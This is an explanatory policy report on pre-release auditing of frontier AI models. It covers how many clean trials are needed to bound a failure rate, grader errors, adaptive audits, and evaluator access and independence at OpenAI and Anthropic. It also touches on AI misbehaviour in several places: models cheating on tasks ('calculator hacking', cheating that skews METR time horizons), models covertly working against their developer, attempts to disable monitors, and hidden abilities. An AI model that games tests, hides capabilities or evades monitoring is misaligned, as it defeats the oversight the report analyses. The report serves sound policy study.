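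Each failure seen in testing raises the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, needs about 45 clean trials to show with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time, and the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, one failure raises the requirement from about 30,000 trials to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Running that many trials is practical for short chatbot answers but much harder when each trial is an agent working for hours. AISI ran its cyber challenge 122 times, and even if every run had been clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 2.4%.

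### What breaks the formula

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, if they resemble public use, and if the auditor recognises every failure.

Attackers build on attempts that nearly worked, so Kaur counts an expert who tries 100 prompts, each building on the last, as one trial. The four outside organisations that found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra therefore count as four trials. Even if they were independent and equally skilled, the formula would rule out only a success rate above 53% for a fifth team like them.

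A failed attack can be strong evidence that a model is safe if the method usually works on unsafe models and rarely on safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt with it provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts from a fixed list that produce no failures, when testers are deciding whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. If the method also broke 85% of safe models, a failed attempt would be weak evidence. Testers can estimate how often a method breaks unsafe models by attacking a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. Auditors should ask developers for the success rate of these attacks because, according to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report it.

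Test prompts also differ from what people type. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, these replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The largest miss for GPT-5.4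 was a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and a real rate of 35.2. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model would have passed before release and then exceeded the limit more than threefold. The researchers trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

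Correlated trials make a test look larger than it is. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, 30,000 prompts count as about 8,800 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900. The correction is approximate, but leaving it out makes a clean run look better than it is.

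Sampling several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that the rate of harmful responses can't be calculated from these figures, although that is the rate users encounter.

The last weakness is the grader, the AI model that testers use to mark transcripts because nobody can read 30,000 of them carefully. If the grader catches only 80% of failures and flags none in 30,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 8,000. Zeloni and colleagues measured how well two graders could tell answers that their source documents supported from answers that they did not. Shown one of each, a cheap grader (GPT-4.1 nano) scored the supported answer higher about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A stronger one (GPT-4o)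 did so 78% of the time, ranging from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best dataset. Newer graders may do better, but the cheap grader's poor performance was easy to miss, because it never produced a malformed score and its explanations were plausible.

Zeloni and colleagues want at least 100 cases labelled independently by two people before a grader can influence a serious decision, and a new check whenever the grading model changes. An auditor can also correct for the grader's mistakes during the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this by having people label a random share of the transcripts and using the grader's mistakes to adjust the estimate. In one experiment this cut the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896, but nearly tripled the number of transcripts needed, to 8,943, because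 the adjusted estimate was less precise.

### Choosing a pass mark

With any pass mark, an auditor will sometimes release an unsafe model and sometimes hold back a safe one. Suppose a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations is unsafe and one that fails once in 100,000 is safe.

| Rule | Unsafe model released | Safe model held back |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 trials, no failures allowed | 5% | 26% |
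| 30,000 trials, up to 3 failures allowed | 65% | Under 0.1% |
| 77,500 trials, up to 3 failures allowed | 5% | 1% |

With 30,000 trials, relaxing the pass mark makes the safe model less likely to fail, but most of the unsafe ones also pass. Only more testing reduces both errors, and the developer or the auditor has to pay for it.

How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful each error would be, and Kaur shows how to calculate it. A regulator might consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and think the model equally likely to be either before testing. The evidence would then have to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 answers and a safe one half as often, this takes 915 trials without a failure. If the unsafe model fails once in 10,000 answers and the safe one half as often, it takes 92,097. A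 company that considers delay more harmful would require fewer trials, so the choice of ratio is partly political and shouldn't be left to the auditor.

Zeloni and colleagues simulated this trade-off for AGO AI Quality Gate, their consultancy's release gate. They compared an old version of a product, which passed 80% to 90% of cases depending on the category, with a new version that was five percentage points worse, unchanged or five points better. A simple rule released the new version if its score was no more than three points below the old one's. AGO instead calculated the probability that the new version was more than three points worse. It blocked the version if that probability was at least 80%, sent it to a person if it was between 40% and 80%, and otherwise released it. Zeloni and colleagues ran each scenario 1,000 times. The table shows the results with 200 test cases.

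| New version | Simple rule releases | AGO releases | AGO sends to a person | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Unchanged | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| Better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

AGO released fewer of the worse versions, but it also held up almost a quarter of the unchanged ones. With only 20 cases, it released 33% of the worse versions and held up nearly half of the unchanged ones. When the researchers raised the threshold for human review from 40% to 50%, using the same evidence, AGO released between 30% and 44% of the worse versions, depending on the number of cases, and at times did no better than the simple rule. The simulation also makes the task easier than it is in practice, because it assumes that every case has been marked correctly.

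AGO never counts missing evidence as a pass, but it doesn't treat it as evidence of failure either. If the grader returns an unusable score, the software sends the case to a person. Recording a zero would make the failed measurement look like a terrible answer, and leaving the case out would make the product look better tested than it was. The distinction matters because a developer has to fix a model that fails, but if the model can't be evaluated, the developer has to give the auditor more time or better access. Apollo Research's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would belong in the second group.

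METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol came out at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. More trials would narrow the range around each estimate without settling which of the three to use. Fixing the scoring rule in advance would produce a single number, but it would still be unreliable. If cheating counts as failure, a model that could have solved the task honestly gets no credit. If METR discards the cheating attempts, it has no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could move its model across a pass mark based on time horizon by rewriting a prompt.

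### Testing without a fixed end

Auditors rarely commit to 30,000 trials and run them all before looking at the results. They look at early results, follow up anything suspicious and stop when they think they know the answer. This is a sensible way to investigate, but it makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. An auditor who checks after every trial and stops as soon as the result looks significant will eventually find a "significant" failure rate in a good model, because every check is another chance of a false positive.

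*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a model must be right at least 83% of the time on every kind of question that makes up 5% or more of its use. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each question, they pick a kind of question where they suspect the model is weak and bet that its accuracy there is only 73%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.27/0.17, or about 1.59, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.73/0.83, or about 0.88. If the model is right 83% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out on average.

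If the model meets the standard, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one unit into 20, however they choose the questions and whenever they stop. An auditor who reaches 20 can therefore declare that the model has a weak spot. If the model's accuracy on some topic were 58%, reaching 20 would take roughly 25 questions on that topic.

Passing the model requires a separate set of bets, in which the auditor wins money when the model does well on questions the auditor expected it to fail. Zhou and colleagues prove that these bets can't usefully begin until the auditor has finished an amount of searching fixed in advance, so the auditor can fail a model early but can't pass it early. A clearance rule could adopt this by requiring a minimum amount of searching before any approval but not before a refusal.

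The researchers tried the method on software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. An automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. In simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed models that had a real weak spot, because they hadn't looked in the right places, even though their statistics were valid. A certificate would therefore need to describe how the auditor searched. The method also ignores any weakness affecting less than a chosen share of use, 5% in these experiments, so it can't rule out a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

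Li and colleagues use similar bets to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. They tested their method on records of real coding sessions, in which an AI grader had sorted the failures into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. The auditor could check the result after every session without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only how often new kinds of failure occur, regardless of their severity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to show up in testing could do unlimited damage. For such events, the auditor has to rely on evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause them or that the safeguards would prevent them.

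### An absolute or a relative standard

A pass mark can be absolute, such as fewer than one failure in 10,000 conversations, or relative, such as no more failures than models already available. China sets numerical pass marks, which a later section covers. AGO's gate is relative, and so was METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals.

The main attraction of a relative standard is that the older model has a record in public use. Williams and colleagues found that assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor gave forecasts about as good overall as their replays, because many rates had hardly changed. The replays were more accurate mainly where behaviour had shifted. If the auditor tests both models with the same prompts and grader, some of the errors will also cancel out. Holding back a model prevents little harm if people can already get everything it offers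 elsewhere.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that fails once in 100 answers and one that fails once in 200. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for a single model takes 299 prompts answered without a failure.

A relative standard can also weaken over time. If each version may be three points worse than the last, five releases could lose 15 points without breaking the rule. An auditor can prevent this by comparing every version with one fixed model. But the standard still permits whatever harm existing models do, and it offers no guidance when a model is the first to have a dangerous ability, as OpenAI believes Astra was in cybersecurity.

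Comparing a new model with an existing one suits some harms better than others. Wrong medical answers are common enough to measure, so an auditor could require a new model to be no worse than a fixed predecessor and also set an absolute limit on the most dangerous errors. For help with a biological weapon, a slightly weaker model already on the market is a poor reason to approve a stronger one, because the added capability might be what first makes the harm possible.

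## Who the auditors are, what they may see and who pays them

The outsiders who check AI models in Britain and the United States work for government institutes, research groups and commercial firms.

### Who checks models now

AISI belongs to the British government's technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards institute in the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs a developer's money, but both rely on developers for early access to models. CAISI arranges this access through agreements, which a later section covers. Public funding doesn't remove every pressure, because both governments want the AI industry to grow.

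The best-known non-profit evaluator is METR. It is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, although the companies let it use their models free of charge. METR also receives funding from AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception and SecureBio in biological risks. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave, and Goodfire, a company, analyses what happens inside them.

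Commercial firms include security testers, such as Irregular, and assurance firms, which check whether a company's controls meet a standard. Desai (2026), whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand models and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She points to a joint service from AIUC and AICPA, the American accountants' body, that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents.

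### From contract to report

Much of METR's published work in 2026 reviews developers' own risk reports. For its review of Anthropic's February section on automated research, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such a reviewer can find flaws in the argument, but the developer has chosen most of the evidence. In a pre-release evaluation, by contrast, the outsider runs its own tests. METR lists two such evaluations for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

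An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one such engagement in unusual detail. The two sides agreed to examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

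For six weeks from early December, the team has access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything else. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies equipment and covers the cost of computing. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee.

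Transluce controls what its report concludes. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell the public if these removals meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests that OpenAI refused. The board committee gets the full text.

A contract clause bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Such a clause would be a serious obstacle in a clearance system, because every model waiting for clearance is unreleased. A clearance law would have to override these clauses, at least so that auditors can share their results with the regulator.

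Other contracts are stricter. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Such a contract lets the developer decide how much of an unfavourable finding the public can check.

### What each kind of access allows

An auditor can verify only those claims that its access covers.

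| What the auditor gets | Claims it can check | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Links support the claims beside them; the product refuses a given set of requests | What the model could do if someone got round the safeguards |
| The model without safeguards, with its chain of thought | The model has, or probably lacks, a dangerous ability; it didn't cheat on the test | Whether it is hiding an ability |
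| The weights, or an interface for retraining the model | Retraining doesn't easily restore an ability that the developer removed | Where the training data came from |
| Training data and its records | The source records are accurate; test questions didn't leak into training | How the company handles incidents |
| Staff, internal logs and records of decisions | Monitoring works in practice; the developer didn't leave out a worse test run | Anything the company hides from the staff and files the auditor sees |

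The first kind of access is enough to check a claim that a chatbot's citations are sound, but a safety case usually needs several kinds. In the earlier example about GPT-6 Astra and biological weapons, testers could measure the refusal rate by sending requests, but they would need OpenAI's internal records to see how quickly the company bans people who keep trying.

The kinds of access an auditor can have aren't levels that each include the ones below, because an auditor can interview staff without seeing the weights. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) defines a pre-deployment audit as one in which the auditor gets an interface for fine-tuning the model or other suitable technical access. A fine-tuning interface lets an auditor retrain a model without holding a copy of it.

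Companies have good reason to keep the weights on their own machines. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having auditors work on site reduces that danger but gives the developer more control over what they do.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit provides rather than the model itself, so a model could fail a very thorough audit.

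| Level | What the audit offers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
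| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company's systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues wrote before the leading companies began to embed evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 had some features of AAL-2, since METR saw extensive internal data and interviewed staff. But it covered only the speed-up of AI research, and AAL-2 calls for a broad look at the company. Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to AAL-1. A law requiring AAL-2 before every release would therefore demand something that no developer has yet shown to work on a launch schedule.

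### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called on AI companies to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators what he called "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for the change, which is that tests of the finished model alone could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

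The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. The Indian Express published both companies' replies. Anthropic said that account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

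On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.

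OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table covers four engagements at the two companies.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing the risks of Anthropic's models and practices | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing what the August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons | A review, with Anthropic's approval |
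| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Finding out whether models covertly work against their developer | Two reports, with possible redactions; statements by staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can verify them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation.

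These arrangements give less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not warn Apollo about her managers' decisions without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

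OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it would not justify using the results to clear a model.

METR's two reports on Anthropic, published on 5 November, show what good access can achieve. The work began in August, before the embedded programme. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with around 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its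 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR showed some independence by disagreeing publicly with Anthropic weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market launch. But the public can't easily check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster. A regulator with the right to read the full report could resolve most of this conflict without publishing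 anything that helps a rival.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

More than 100 researchers and others signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. Under its conditions, a developer should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their payment depend on what they find. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, appears to break the second condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation work directly. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is awkward for a different reason. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire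 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Unpaid evaluators also have ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a small field where the same people and donors recur. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and whose donors often worry about AI catastrophes.

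In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluation. He finds that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These are real gaps, and Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. But his evidence concerns ties between people and doesn't show that anyone softened a finding. The shared donors may have more influence on which risks get examined than on the findings, which could help explain why outsiders test for weapons and loss of control more than for everyday harms.

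The strongest evidence on whether such conflicts matter comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

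The researchers worked with the regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians returned to repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

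The main lesson from Gujarat applies to AI, since AI developers also choose who examines them. A clearance law could copy the payment pool by charging every developer a fee and having a regulator pay the auditors. Random assignment would be harder because Gujarat had enough plants and auditors to assign at random, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and perhaps one or two groups able to judge a given risk. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and rotate the job among the few that qualify.

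Repeat measurement works only partly for AI audits. A second team can resend the same harmful requests to the same version of a model, or click through the same links, and catch an auditor who reported false numbers. The team can't settle whether a model is hiding an ability, because no test gives the true answer. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit to compare their readings with, and the regulator could punish plants that exceeded it. Truthful reports on an AI model would have less effect if the developer remained free to launch it.

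A payment pool would also not remove the pressure on auditors who take no fee. METR accepts no money from Anthropic but can't do its work there unless Anthropic gives it access. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to avoid offending the developer, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this. Auditors would need a legal right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

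### Whether audits would work

Experts broadly favour third-party audits before deployment. Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such audits would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information scored slightly higher, at 70% to 91%. Only 7.9% of the experts, or about six people, worked in industry. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Critics of auditing mostly doubt these assumptions.

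Audit teams may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell, a security consultant, told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He compared METR's team with the much larger groups of examiners who work inside big banks. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports his view. Three outside researchers had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

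A small team can still answer a narrow question. METR reports that one of its staff found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring within three weeks, and that a pair from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose increasing the supply of auditors by setting up an accreditation programme and letting specialists form consortia. But some rules to protect auditors' independence would reduce the supply. The companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, and cooling-off periods would take more people out of a very small pool.

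A deeper objection is that auditors have no settled method to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra was writing for herself, but she works at METR and would benefit if audits became compulsory, so her scepticism goes against her own interest. She would rather the evidence itself were public, because standards can't develop out of private judgements.

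Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer. The developer would state its safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or refute each one and publish the result. This would work well for a claim such as "our monitor catches 95% of attempts to disable it", which a team could test with staged attempts, but badly for "the model doesn't want to deceive us". A clearance rule could start with testable claims and require the developer to publish its evidence for the rest.

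The remaining objection is that the public may mistake a narrow check for a general guarantee. In a White House accord, large AI companies voluntarily promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai notes that it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with work of very different quality, and an outside firm could even assess controls it had helped design.

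Brundage and colleagues propose limiting the danger with a standard report that states each audit's scope and assurance level. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Without such a body, a company unhappy with a strict auditor could hire a more lenient one and still truthfully tell the public that an independent expert had examined its model.

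## The release decision and release in stages

Once the auditor has reported, someone has to decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, company leaders make that decision. Under mandatory clearance, an outside authority would make it.

### From application to decision

Suppose a developer applies to a licensing authority to release a new chatbot. The developer submits a digital fingerprint of the exact model, the training-data record, the citation test results, its safety case and the auditor's report. The authority's staff check that nothing is missing and compare the evidence with pass marks published in advance. A named official then signs the decision, because the auditor shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable.

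In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a gate like this as the last of four phases in regulating the models that take the most computing power to train. If independent tests did not show that a model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing release outright.

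| Decision | When it fits | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The evidence meets every pass mark | Offer the model to everyone |
| Release with conditions | The evidence covers only some users or functions | Offer the model within those limits |
| More work | Tests are incomplete, or the developer can fix the fault | Keep testing and apply again |
| Refusal | The model has a dangerous ability that safeguards don't contain | Keep the model out of public use, or appeal |

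An authority that is unsure will be tempted to approve a model on condition that the developer adds another filter. This may achieve little. Three filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss one in 1,000 if their failures were unrelated, but filters built on the same model or training data tend to fail together. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives an upper limit on the combined miss rate:

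γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂ε₃

Here γ is the chance of a shared fault that could defeat every filter, and each ε is one filter's own miss rate. If γ is 2%, the limit is about 2.1%, and a fourth filter with the same weakness would lower it only to about 2.0%. An official who wants a lower limit should ask for a different kind of safeguard, such as checks on who may use the function.

The law also has to specify what happens when a deadline passes without a finding. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market from 1960 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval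 for every new drug.

The American proposals that would allow an AI model's release unless officials block it in time resemble the 1938 rule. They would work badly if the authority were short of staff. Requiring approval before release would let an understaffed authority hold up a safe model indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would keep the model in testing until the authority decides, start the review period when the file is complete, require the authority to give written reasons for any extension, and let the developer challenge the extension in court.

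### A permission that software can check

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposed issuing the permission as a digitally signed certificate. The authority would score an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. It would approve the system only if every score reached the threshold for that country and use. With a threshold of 70, a system that scored 60 on human control and 90 on everything else would fail, despite an average of 84. Where safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to exceed the threshold. If required evidence were missing, the authority would refuse the application or pass it to a person.

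The certificate would record the permitted use, any conditions, the expiry date and whether the authority had revoked it. A hospital's or insurer's software could check all this before relying on the system, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

Under Saparning's scoring rule, a more dangerous system would reach the threshold more easily, because the scales for risk and effects on third parties measure how much harm a system may do. Those two scales would have to be reversed. It is also doubtful that anyone can score alignment reliably from 0 to 100, since METR could not settle on one figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The digital signature would show whether anyone had altered the evidence after filing it, but not whether the evidence was true.

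Saparning would also clear a particular system for a particular use, such as one clinical task in one hospital, but a public chatbot has no single use. The expiry date and the power to revoke would help most with wide release. Cloud companies could refuse to run a model whose certificate had lapsed.

### Who signs at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards on models with dangerous abilities. The group can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

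OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so parts of this procedure may have changed.

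Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in version 3, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The two then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

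Anthropic's board and trust have to approve the report themselves only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. This extra approval is sensible because a company under competitive pressure can nearly always make that argument.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release. It publishes a separate analysis for a new public model only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April, or if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly, so an objection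 could arrive after the model is on sale, and it would not bind the company.

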